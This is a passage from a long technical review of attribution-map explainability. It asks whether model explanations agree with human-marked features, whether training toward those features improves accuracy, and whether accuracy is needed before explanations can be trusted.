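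The chance baseline is the labelled sound's share of the recording, or 0.15 for a sound that lasts 1.5 of the 10 seconds. All five models exceeded it, by 0.094 to 0.152 on average. But a model that reacted to any sound at all could also beat this baseline, because much of each recording contains only steady noise, and silencing that noise may change little. When Morais and colleagues made sounds overlap, the other sounds in the scene received more mass than the labelled one in every model (0.427 to 0.472, against 0.323 to 0.396), though this may be because there were often more of them.

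They also tested reliance directly, by removing, repeating or reordering sounds so that the correct answer changed. Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate model, changed its answer in 45.9% of these cases, and Audio Flamingo Next, the least accurate, in 22.8%. Qwen3-Omni therefore seems to rely more on the decisive sounds, a difference that did not show up in attribution mass. Part of the gap may be due to general instability, since Qwen3-Omni also lost more accuracy when the changes were irrelevant to the question (5.6 percentage points, against 1.3).

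### Right and wrong answers from one audio model

Morais and colleagues made the within-model comparison by fitting a logistic regression for each model, using the mass on the labelled sound to predict whether an answer was correct. In all five models, answers with more mass on that sound were more likely to be correct. An extra 0.1 of mass multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.06 to 1.34, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to between 61% and 67%.

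For two models, the raw averages conflict with the regressions, because mass was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Audio Flamingo Next averaged 0.367 on wrong answers and 0.307 on right ones, and Qwen3-Omni averaged 0.364 and 0.324. All four figures are higher than any model's overall average, so they must come from a different set of questions or a different version of the mass score. That makes the conflict hard to resolve, especially as Audio Flamingo Next has the strongest positive effect in the regressions.

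Question type could explain some of the regression results because the regression, as described, controls for scene but not for question type. Existence questions get the most positive attribution in every model. When the sound is present, Audio Flamingo Next answers about 60% of them correctly, which is better than it does on ordering and counting. Qwen3-Omni answers 61% correctly, which is worse than it does on either. This difference alone would strengthen the link between attribution mass and accuracy for Audio Flamingo Next and weaken it for Qwen3-Omni, and their links are in fact the strongest and weakest of the five models. Comparing right and wrong answers within each question type would remove this effect.

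A cruder measure shows almost no difference. It counts how often the labelled sound gets more mass than its duration would predict:

| Model | Above the duration baseline, all answers | Above the duration baseline, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.4% | 72.5% |

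Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the right sound and then misinterpret it. The threshold for having found the right sound is too low to establish this for a single answer, because a map of pure noise would often pass it. Wrong answers also pass it nearly as often as answers in general, so failing it is a poor sign that an answer is wrong.

### Words that people mark

For text, words that people mark as decisive can serve as the reference in place of planted features. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 people to classify reviews or answer common-sense questions and to mark the words that justified their choice. They compared these rationales with attention rollout and LRP maps from 16 transformer language models, all small by current standards. From each map they kept the highest-scoring words, about as many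 as people had marked (roughly 30% of the text), and calculated the F1 score of the overlap.

Larger models generally predicted better, so Jakobsen and colleagues expected them to agree better with people too. But agreement fell with size in five of the six combinations of data set and explanation method, significantly in four. In the sixth, the common-sense questions with LRP, it rose significantly. On those questions, the same 16 models' agreement with people rose or fell with size depending on the explanation method, so at least one of those trends can't be a reliable guide to the words the models used.

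The agreement is also very low. If people mark 30% of the words and a program picks 30% at random, its precision, recall and F1 score are all about 0.3. The 16 models averaged an F1 score of 0.29 with LRP, and DistilRoBERTa, a compressed model, stood out with the highest score, 0.36. A downward trend among scores this close to chance is weak evidence that larger models rely less on the marked words.

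The words people mark as their reasons for an answer, called rationales, depend on who is asked. The annotators came from six groups defined by age and ethnicity, and even when all six chose the same answer, they marked different words. For a question about where people stand in a line outside, someone who answers "bus depot" might mark "people standing" or "a line outside". On the reviews, the models' maps mostly agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity. A model that matched a group's answers well did not necessarily match its rationales.

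*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that greater similarity to human visual attention went with better performance for a recurrent and a convolutional architecture, but not for XLNet, a transformer. XLNet nevertheless performed best.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) also studied explanations that language models give of their own classifications by picking out words from the text, and measured agreement and faithfulness separately. Intervening on the words that people had marked had a strong effect on the models' ability to give the correct answer, which is better evidence of reliance than an overlap score. But the faithfulness tests covered only correct predictions, so they can't show whether the marked words matter less when a model is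 wrong. The study's data on forced labour also illustrate the problem of difficulty, because clear keywords made the texts easier to classify and the human rationales more consistent.

### Reasons that models write

Several newer studies compare the reasons that models write with the reasons that people write. They mostly find that the two improve together across models:

- *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that models whose scores agreed more with a human rater's, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to give reasons closer in meaning to the rater's.
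- *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that judge which of two responses people prefer. Accuracy and consistency with people's reasons generally rose together, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than that of a model with similar accuracy. Even the best models reached only about 0.4.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 across judge models between coverage of the human reasons and agreement with the human verdict.

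The last figure is less relevant than it looks, because it uses the verdict that a separate program infers from the judge's written reasons, not the verdict the judge gave. Both quantities therefore describe the same text, and a text that repeats people's reasons will usually imply their verdict.

*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) compared chains of reasoning from the same model. For each question, it generated several chains and selected the one that best matched the reasoning people prefer. For several models, including GPT-4o, this gave higher accuracy than taking the most common answer. The question's difficulty can't explain the gain, because the chains all answer the same question. However, a chain that closely follows good human reasoning is likely to end at the right answer, so the match with human reasoning is not independent of accuracy.

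None of these comparisons measures which parts of the input a model relies on, because a model could write the reasons a person would give and still base its answer on something else.

### Faithfulness when the prediction is wrong

Two studies from 2026 compare models on faithfulness, which can be measured without human labels. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written explanation helps another model predict its answers to similar cases. For example, an explanation that raises the second model's accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 30% of its errors. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. This share rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly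 and that size stops mattering past a modest level of capability.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares correct with incorrect predictions. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same thing. Three language models did this on ten data sets and scored how much each field or word had mattered. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring features, a larger share each time, and plotted the F1 score of the new predictions. A smaller area under this curve counts as greater faithfulness. The test doesn't measure agreement, because nobody marked which fields should decide the answer.

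Only Claude-4.6-Sonnet's own explanations showed a large gap between correct and wrong predictions. The area was 0.471 lower for correct predictions with a plain prompt, and 0.480 lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced the gap to 0.090. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1, the gap was never more than 0.05. The gap was also close to zero for methods that compute scores from outside the model by altering the records, whichever model they explained.

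Teofili and colleagues suggest that harder cases may cause both mistakes and less coherent explanations. The scoring could also produce such a gap. Suppose two listings describe the same camera, but the model labels them a non-match because the prices differ, and it correctly gives price the highest score. Without the prices, it correctly labels them a match. If F1 compares predictions with the true answers, as the definition suggests, removing the prices raises F1, and a faithful explanation gets a bad score. Claude-4.6-Sonnet described its method as giving the highest scores to fields that differ between the records, so its explanations might be especially affected. But the outside methods should be affected too, and their gap was near zero. Counting how often the model's answer changes, whether or not the new answer is right, would show how much of the gap is real.

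## What happens to accuracy when models are trained to use the labelled pattern

To test whether relying on the labelled pattern makes a model more accurate, researchers can train the same network twice, once normally and once under pressure to use the pattern, and compare the results. This is more informative than comparing finished models, which can't answer the question because something else, such as a better architecture, could improve both accuracy and reliance on the pattern. However, the pressure usually acts on an attribution map, and a network can change its map without changing what it relies on.

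### Penalising attribution outside the label

Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures only how wrong the answers are. To influence which features the network uses, researchers add a second term:

loss = classification loss + λ × attribution outside the labelled pattern,

where λ sets how much the map counts compared with the answers. Only the training inputs need labels for the pattern.

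Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a version of this for neural networks that uses gradients as the map. Their penalty is

λ × Σ (A × g)²,

summed over every feature of every training input. A is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g is the gradient, with respect to that feature, of the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. They chose to shrink the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

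The logarithms keep the penalty effective when the model is confident. In a two-class model with probability p, whose raw score changes at rate s as a feature changes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p)s. At p = 0.99 that is about 0.01s, so a penalty on it would barely discourage a confident model from using a forbidden feature. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p)s, which is −0.98s at the same p.

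Ross and colleagues tried the penalty on pictures of 5 by 5 coloured pixels that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the middle of the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Since either rule is enough to classify the pictures, the switch need not change accuracy.

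In Ross and colleagues' decoy experiment, accuracy depended heavily on which feature the network used. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images (255 − 25 × the digit) but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on test digits without squares. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the problem. The set-up was very favourable, though, because the shortcut was in a known place, the digit was nearly always enough to give the answer, and the shortcut was useless on the test images.

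### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues, whose comparison of 84 networks found low agreement with human clicks among the most accurate ones, also built a training method to raise it. Their neural harmonizer works like this for each photograph that has a click map:

1. Compute the network's gradient saliency map.
2. Blur and shrink both maps repeatedly, to get copies at several resolutions.
3. Standardise every copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
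4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each resolution (the square root of the summed squared differences) and add up the distances.
6. Multiply the total by a constant and add it to the classification loss, along with a standard penalty on large weights.

Photographs without a click map contribute only to the ordinary part of the loss.

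Comparing maps at several resolutions reduces the penalty for near misses, which is useful because clicks are imprecise. If people click only the last pixel in a row of four, a map that highlights only the third pixel and a map that highlights only the first both have a distance of 2.45 from the clicks at full resolution. When the resolution is halved by averaging neighbouring pairs, the third-pixel map matches the clicks exactly, so its distance is 0, while the first-pixel map's distance is 1.41. Standardising removes differences in scale, so a network can't reduce the penalty by making all its gradients smaller.

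Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way in 2022. The vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. They found similar improvements for two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. A third, EfficientNetB0, agreed with people much more after the training but was only slightly more accurate.

So agreement and accuracy can rise together, even on ordinary test photographs. Training probably also changed which features the harmonised transformer relies on, because it behaved more like people in the fragment experiment, which doesn't use maps.

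It is less clear that the new reliance caused the gain in accuracy. Fel and colleagues trained the harmonised networks themselves, but used the original developers' weights for the networks without the harmonizer. They checked that their training recipe alone reproduces the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50, but mention no such check for the transformer, so some of its 4% gain may come from the recipe. Swapping the click maps between photographs would be another useful control. If accuracy still rose, the location of the clicks could not be the reason.

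### Masks from a second network

Human labels are expensive, so *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with masks from a second network trained alongside the classifier. Its method, ALIGN, alternates between training the two networks. The masking network learns to mark a small, smooth region that, unlike the rest of the picture, makes the classifier confident of the right answer. The classifier learns to make its Grad-CAM maps match that region. This procedure doesn't prevent the mask from including a shortcut. If the classifier is confident whenever a picture contains green pasture, the masking network may well mark the pasture.

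ALIGN was tested under changed conditions using four collections of photographs that share the same five classes, with training on one collection and testing on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations and less accurate than plain training in the other 4. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, against 64.6% for plain training. Depending on the training collection, the difference ranged from a gain of 6.0 percentage points for LabelMe to a loss of 2.9 points for SUN09.

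They also replaced the learned masks with two cruder targets. One was the output of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program for outlining the things in a picture. The other was simply the brightness of each pixel. The accuracies on test photographs from the same collection were:

| Target for the maps | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
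| SAM outlines | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| Learned masks | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Compared with having no target, the outlines lowered accuracy on all four collections and the brightness target lowered it on three, so Hong and colleagues' claim that both are improvements is mostly wrong for accuracy on these collections. The brightness target gave higher accuracy than the outlines on all four, and on VOC2007 it did as well as the learned masks. Brightness has no particular connection with the object, so the gain on VOC2007 is poor evidence that focusing on the object helps. The outlines aren't a fair stand-in for careful human labels, because SAM sometimes selects the background.

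### Distractor erasure tuning

Training can also improve agreement while aiming to keep accuracy the same. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, start from a finished network and make it insensitive to the loss of irrelevant regions, which they call distractors. The method finds these regions without labels by searching each image for the smallest mask that keeps the network's output almost the same when a uniform colour replaces everything outside it. It then adjusts the network so that its outputs on the masked and whole images match each other and stay close to the original network's output. It repeats the two steps with smaller and smaller masks.

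In one test, they planted a barely visible patch of noise in every chest X-ray from a healthy patient, and the network learned to rely on the patch alone. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. After tuning, the masks matched the patch with an IoU of 0.82, compared with 0.53 for the best of four standard methods and 0 for Grad-CAM. The tuned network gave the same answers as the original on all the X-rays. On a harder version of the digit task, the IoU was 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the best standard method, and 99.6% of the answers stayed the same.

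This is useful for finding out what a network does, since the tuned copy is easier to explain and makes nearly the same predictions. But in the X-ray test, the labelled region is the shortcut, a patch of noise added to the image. Even with excellent agreement, the network is useless for diagnosing pneumonia in a hospital that doesn't add these patches to its X-rays.

### X-ray networks tuned toward and away from the label

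If using the labelled pattern makes a network accurate, then training it to use everything except the pattern ought to do harm. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, tried both. They trained a DenseNet to recognise lung conditions in X-rays, then tuned copies of it on 668 further X-rays in which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. The penalty pushed the Grad-CAM map into the outline for one copy and out of it for another. The hit rate in this table is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the outline:

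| Network | Atelectasis, AUROC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUROC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Tuned toward the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Tuned away from it | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and an enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the central part of the chest. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUROC rose by 0.04 whether the model was tuned toward the outlines or away from them, so the improvement must come from the extra training and not from agreement with the outlines. Someone who had tuned only toward the outlines would have seen agreement and AUROC rise together and might have credited the outlines.

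A larger test in the same study used three architectures, each with and without earlier training on other radiology images, and four explanation methods, making 24 combinations. AUROC was higher after tuning toward the outlines than after tuning away from them in 18 of the 24. The average difference across all 24 was 0.03 in favor of tuning toward the outlines.

But the combinations with the largest changes in agreement were not the ones with the largest changes in AUROC. With LRP maps, the tuning hardly worked, and the reported masses on the outlined region differed by at most 0.013 between the two directions. AUROC still differed by 0.04 on average. With SmoothGrad maps for one transformer, the masses differed by 0.174 and the AUROCs by 0.001. Across the 23 combinations with published figures for both, the correlation between the two differences is −0.27, which is compatible with no relationship.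 Baniecki and colleagues trained each network with only one random seed, so much of the variation may be noise.

It is hard to tell whether the networks moved their reliance in and out of the outline or kept using the same pixels while their maps changed. If their reliance moved, other parts of an X-ray must be about as informative as the outlined part. It is certainly possible that only the maps changed, since Bhalla and colleagues trained networks whose gradients pointed to the top left corner of every picture, whatever it contained, with no loss of accuracy.

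### A penalty that changes the map but not the model

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked for this in text by penalising one kind of map and then examining the other kinds. They trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with labels for the words that carry the sentiment. Earlier work had found that such a penalty improves accuracy on text from other sources, and had attributed the improvement to greater reliance on the labelled words.

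One kind of training adds the penalty to the loss in the usual way. The other minimises the classification loss while keeping the mismatch between the map and the label within a strict upper limit. In the table below, agreement is the AUC over words for three kinds of map: attention in the top layer, attention rollout, and DecompX. DecompX follows information through the whole network, and no penalty was applied to its maps. The last column is the average over four collections of reviews from other sources. All figures are averages over 15 random seeds.

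| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on rollout | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled agreement for that map and left the other two unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfies the penalty in its top layer and keeps using the unlabelled words in the layers below. F1 on other sources still rose by about a point. The penalty on rollout produced nearly the same gain without noticeably changing any of the three maps, so the gain can't depend on greater reliance on the labelled words. The gain came mostly from fewer bad training runs, which a penalty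 could achieve just by making training more stable.

Only the strict limit on rollout raised agreement on all three maps, which suggests that the model's reliance really did shift. Under that limit, F1 fell by about three points on the same source and two on the others. A strict limit on a gradient-based map lowered F1 further, from 91 to 76 on one collection of film reviews. Ferreira and colleagues got their word labels from a rule instead of asking people to justify each answer, and a rule could easily leave out words that matter. If the label for "not a good film" covered only "good", a model that relied only on that word would get the sentence wrong.

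Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar disconnect in images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, they trained networks to ignore everything outside an expert's mask. This improved performance when the test images differed from the training images, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the saliency maps had moved toward the expert's features. They suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by something in a particular part of the image. For example, a difference in contrast between two X-ray machines affects every pixel, including those inside the mask.

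More recent results for text are no more encouraging. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports training four language models to direct their attention to human rationales on 14 tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations, about the number expected by chance. None of GPT-Neo's improvements was consistent across training runs.

### Test data with and without the shortcut

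Suppose a penalty does change what a model relies on. Whether accuracy then rises or falls depends on whether the shortcut still works in the test data. Take again the kahikatea photographs in which the canopy is sharp enough to identify 80% of the time, and suppose the pasture matches the answer in 95% of photographs, blurred or not. In the last column, the pasture has nothing to do with the answer:

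| The model relies on | Accuracy, shortcut intact | Accuracy, shortcut broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture only | 95% | 50% |
| Trees, and pasture if the canopy is blurred | 99% | 90% |
| Trees only | 90% | 90% |

A penalty that turns the pasture model into the trees-only model raises agreement, lowers accuracy by 5 points on photographs from the same flights, and raises it by 40 points on the others. If the model already used the trees wherever it could, the penalty still raises agreement, but it lowers accuracy by 9 points on the same flights and doesn't improve it elsewhere. In that case, the penalty would improve accuracy only if the pasture became actively misleading.

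The network trained on the decoy digits is like the pasture model. With the grey squares intact, it was right on 99.6% of its training images, compared with 98% for a network that could use only the digits. A penalty that stopped it from using the squares should therefore lower accuracy by a point or two while the squares still predict the digit, and recover about 40 points once they no longer do. A developer who tested only on images with intact squares would see agreement rise and accuracy fall, and might well discard the better model.

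Accuracy can also rise on data from the same source, as it did with the harmonizer. Removing a shortcut can't explain this gain, because the shortcut still works on that data. The label may instead help by marking the relevant parts of an image when the training images alone don't make them clear. Ross and colleagues found signs that explanations can reduce the amount of training data a network needs. Fel and colleagues suspect that their method suits transformers especially well because transformers, unlike convolutional networks, have no built-in preference for combining nearby pixels.

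New test data alone do not make the penalty worthwhile. Under the strict limit, the review classifier apparently relied more on the labelled words, but its performance still fell on reviews from other sources. The words outside the label were presumably as useful on the new reviews as on the old ones. Agreement and accuracy rise together only if the new data make a cue the model was using unreliable and the labelled pattern contains enough information to replace it.

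## Whether accuracy is a prerequisite for trustworthy explanations

Under the strict limit, Ferreira and colleagues' review classifier became less accurate, while its explanations came to match the label better. If an explanation deserves trust only when the model is accurate, these explanations became less trustworthy. Researchers often require accuracy before they look at any explanation, as Ismail and colleagues did when they left out the less accurate time series networks.

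### The argument for requiring accuracy

The idea that trustworthy explanations require an accurate model is older than most attribution methods. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, criticised statisticians for relying almost entirely on models that assume a particular process generated the data. He argued that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, not nature's, so they may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. Algorithms that make no such assumption can be more accurate, and he thought they could also be more informative.

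Applied to attribution maps, the argument goes like this:

1. An explanation describes a model.
2. It therefore reveals something about the world only if the model has captured a real relation.
3. A model that has captured the relation predicts new cases well.
4. So if a model predicts badly, its explanation is a poor guide to the world.

Murdoch and colleagues advise maximizing both predictive accuracy (the model's fit to the data) and descriptive accuracy (much the same as faithfulness). They add that good average accuracy isn't enough. For example, errors shouldn't be concentrated in one class, and nobody should trust interpretations of a model that changes dramatically when it is trained on slightly less data. Raising one kind of accuracy can also lower the other, because a simple model is easy to describe but may predict poorly on complex data.

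Newer proposals still start from this idea. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades interpretation methods in five tiers, and the lowest tier requires both kinds of accuracy, along with relevance to the people who will use the explanation. Yu also co-wrote the earlier framework. The paper widens predictive accuracy into a "reality check" with several performance measures, each calculated separately for important subgroups. The highest tier requires new experiments that confirm what the explanation suggested.

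The argument's conclusion concerns what an explanation reveals about the world. It doesn't follow that an explanation of a bad model misdescribes the model.

### Learning from a model and debugging one

The pasture model is much less accurate on photographs from a dry March than on the original ones, but its map for a given photograph doesn't depend on the set used to measure accuracy. The accuracy figure therefore can't determine whether the map is faithful.

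Engineers need explanations to find out why a model fails, so they need them before the model improves. Murdoch and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that descriptive accuracy can matter more when auditing a model, for example for fairness.

The same goes for someone who wants to challenge a decision, a purpose that Sanchez and Yu emphasise. If a program denies a patient insurance cover, she needs to know what it based the decision on, and evidence that it predicts badly strengthens her case. Putting predictive accuracy in the lowest tier for every purpose therefore seems too strict.

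Explanations of bad models can mislead because software often rescales an attribution map so that its highest score is 1. If a barely trained network's output changes by at most 0.001 whatever the picture contains, a faithful explanation would show that nothing in the picture matters much. After rescaling, however, the network's map can look as definite as any other. An engineer should therefore check how much the output changes before reading the map.

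### Accuracy relative to what is attainable

Even for learning about the world, low accuracy doesn't prove that a model missed the relation. Suppose that a faulty program flips 30% of the kahikatea labels at random. The flips have nothing to do with the pictures, so no model can expect to match more than 70% of the labels on new photographs. A model that is right about the trees in a share c of photographs matches the recorded label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

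measured accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c.

| Right about the trees | Measured accuracy with 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 97.5% | 69% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

A model that relies on exactly the right pattern and misclassifies one photograph in 40 can score 69% when the labels are noisy. A model that scores 69% on clean labels misclassifies nearly one photograph in three. A requirement of 80% accuracy would reject both models, although the first has learned almost everything there is to learn.

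A model's accuracy should be judged against the best attainable accuracy, which is hard to determine. If two people each assign one of two labels to the same photographs and make random errors 30% of the time, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. We can calculate the error rate, and therefore the 70% ceiling, from that agreement. But people tend to mislabel the same blurred photographs, which raises their agreement and makes the ceiling look higher than it is. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, suggests building the best predictive model available as another benchmark and measuring how far the explanatory model falls short of it. The predictive model's accuracy is only a lower limit on what is attainable, since a better model may exist.

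Noisy labels also make good and mediocre models harder to tell apart. The gap between 100% and 90% shrinks to 4 percentage points. With 500 test photographs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points.

Supporters of the accuracy requirement already judge models by comparing them with other models. Sanchez and Yu's main example is the iterative random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and looks for combinations of features that recur. When biologists used it to predict how human cells cut and rejoin RNA, it reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary random forest. Sanchez and Yu count this as passing the lowest tier, though a fixed threshold might well have excluded it.

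Accuracy can be low for other reasons that leave the learned pattern intact, such as a badly chosen threshold, and some of Matveieva and Polishchuk's weaker molecular models had good maps. But the requirement doesn't disappear altogether. A model that does no better than chance on the true labels, even in how it ranks the inputs, has given no sign of capturing the relation, so a map of it is no evidence about kahikatea. (A model that is nearly always wrong is different, because it has probably learned the relation with the labels swapped.)

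### Accuracy and the stability of feature rankings

In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) deliberately made models less accurate to see how their explanations changed. They used 25 real two-class data sets, on subjects ranging from appendicitis to phishing websites. They kept the test data fixed, trained on smaller and smaller shares of the rest, and repeated the training on 200 random resamples. Each time, they ranked the features by importance using eight combinations of a model and an explanation method, such as SHAP or LIME.

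They scored the rankings in two ways:

- Trueness is the share of resamples that give the most common top three features, in the same order. Nobody knows the true ranking for these data sets, so this is only an upper limit on how often a method finds it.
- Stability is the average similarity between pairs of rankings, based on how many swaps of neighbours turn one top ten into the other. Swaps near the top count for more, and identical rankings score 1.

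Both scores rose with accuracy, which Liu and Udell measured by F1 and grouped into three bands (0.5 to 0.65, 0.65 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1). SHAP with boosted trees scored highest in the lowest band, but in the highest band the plain coefficients of a logistic regression gave the best rankings for a model as a whole.

The trueness score is weak evidence that a method finds the correct top three features. If 180 of the 200 resamples give the same top three, trueness is 0.90. The method is then right in 90% of resamples if that top three is correct, but in at most 10% if it is wrong. A method that always listed the features alphabetically would score 1 on both measures.

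Accuracy may not have caused the improvement either. Smaller training sets make models less accurate, but they also make models differ more between resamples, so faithful explanations of those models should differ more too. Liu and Udell describe trueness and stability as the components of descriptive accuracy, but both scores penalise a method for correctly reporting that two models rely on different features. Flipping some of the test labels could separate the two effects, because measured accuracy would fall while every model and every ranking stayed the same.

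The results support the warning about unstable models. A ranking from one model trained on little data is a poor guide to the ranking another sample would produce, and low accuracy may be a sign that there was too little data.

### Predicting well with the wrong model

Shmueli's main distinction, between explanatory and predictive modelling, gives reasons to doubt that high accuracy is enough to justify trust, whether or not it is necessary. Explanatory modelling tests a theory about causes, while predictive modelling aims to predict new observations. ("Explanation" here means an account of causes in the world, not an attribution map.) Prediction needs only an association between the inputs and the outcome, so a model can predict well without representing the causes correctly.

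Sometimes a wrong model even predicts better than the correct one. For a numerical outcome,

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance,

where bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance comes from having a limited sample. Suppose that a tree's growth depends strongly on rainfall and slightly on soil acidity, which is unrelated to rainfall. In standard units, the effect of acidity is 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1. With 50 trees, estimating the effect of acidity adds about 1/50 = 0.02 to the expected squared error, while leaving acidity out adds only 0.1² = 0.01. The model that ignores a real cause therefore predicts better. With 1,000 trees, estimating the effect adds only 0.001, and the correct model predicts better.

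Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, looked for conditions under which the model that predicts better also estimates a causal effect better. They simulated 28,800 data sets of 100 observations each and fitted about 1.7 million regression models. The simulations include a treatment that may affect an outcome, and four other variables: a cause of both, a cause of the outcome only, a cause of the treatment only, and an effect of both. A model can estimate the treatment's effect without bias if it includes the shared cause and leaves out the shared effect.

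One study compared models that contained the same variables but made different assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution and how it depends on the variables. When the variables allowed an unbiased estimate, better prediction usually went with a smaller error in the estimated effect. This was true in 95% to 99% of data sets, depending on the scenario, for outcomes with only a lower limit, and in 63% to 94% for outcomes with limits on both sides. When the variables did not allow an unbiased estimate, the link was inconsistent, and models that predicted better were often more likely to show an effect where none existed.

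A small example shows why the choice of variables matters so much. Suppose that watering has no effect on a tree's growth, but both make its crown greener:

greenness = watering + growth + noise,

where all three terms on the right are independent and have a variance of 1. Without greenness, the best prediction of growth ignores watering, which is correct, and has a squared error of 1. With greenness, the best prediction is

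growth = 0.5 × greenness − 0.5 × watering,

and the squared error falls to 0.5. The better model really does rely on watering, so a faithful map would show it. But anyone who concluded that watering stunts trees would be wrong. Watering is a suppressor here, because it helps the model work out how much of the greenness is due to growth.

So prediction can substitute for explanation after someone has chosen suitable variables on other grounds. Choosing them by accuracy wouldn't work, because it would favour adding greenness. Scholz and Bürkner studied simple regressions with a few variables, but the developer of an image network usually gives it every pixel, with no causal theory about which to leave out.

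### Two models with identical test results

An accurate model can also contain a fault that no test on ordinary data reveals. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a "separation theorem" about such cases in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. The theorem covers every check that a tester can calculate from a sample of inputs, correct answers and model outputs, including accuracy, AUROC and calibration (whether predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time). Under the theorem, two models can agree exactly on all these checks and still differ by any chosen amount in what they call explanation fidelity. The models' accuracy after deployment can also differ by any chosen amount below 50 percentage points.

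The proof constructs such a pair. Here it is for a camera with an infrared channel, v, that was switched off for all the test photographs:

1. Let model f give each photograph a score s and ignore v.
2. Let model f′ give the score s + W × v, where W is a large number.
3. In every test photograph v = 0, so both models give the same score and get the same result on every check.
4. The gradient with respect to v is 0 for f and W for f′, so the difference between their gradients can be as large as anyone likes.
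5. After deployment, someone switches the channel on. Where v = 1, the score of f′ shifts by W, and many of its answers become wrong.

In a numerical test with W = 8, fidelity fell from 1 to below 0.19, and accuracy after deployment was 0.82 for one model and 0.41 for the other.

The theorem assumes that the tester uses only samples from the original data, and that these samples never activate the extra input. "Fidelity" here has the unusual meaning of how close a model's gradients are to a reference, in this case the gradients of f. A perfectly faithful gradient map of f′ would therefore get a low fidelity score, because f′ relies on something that f ignores.

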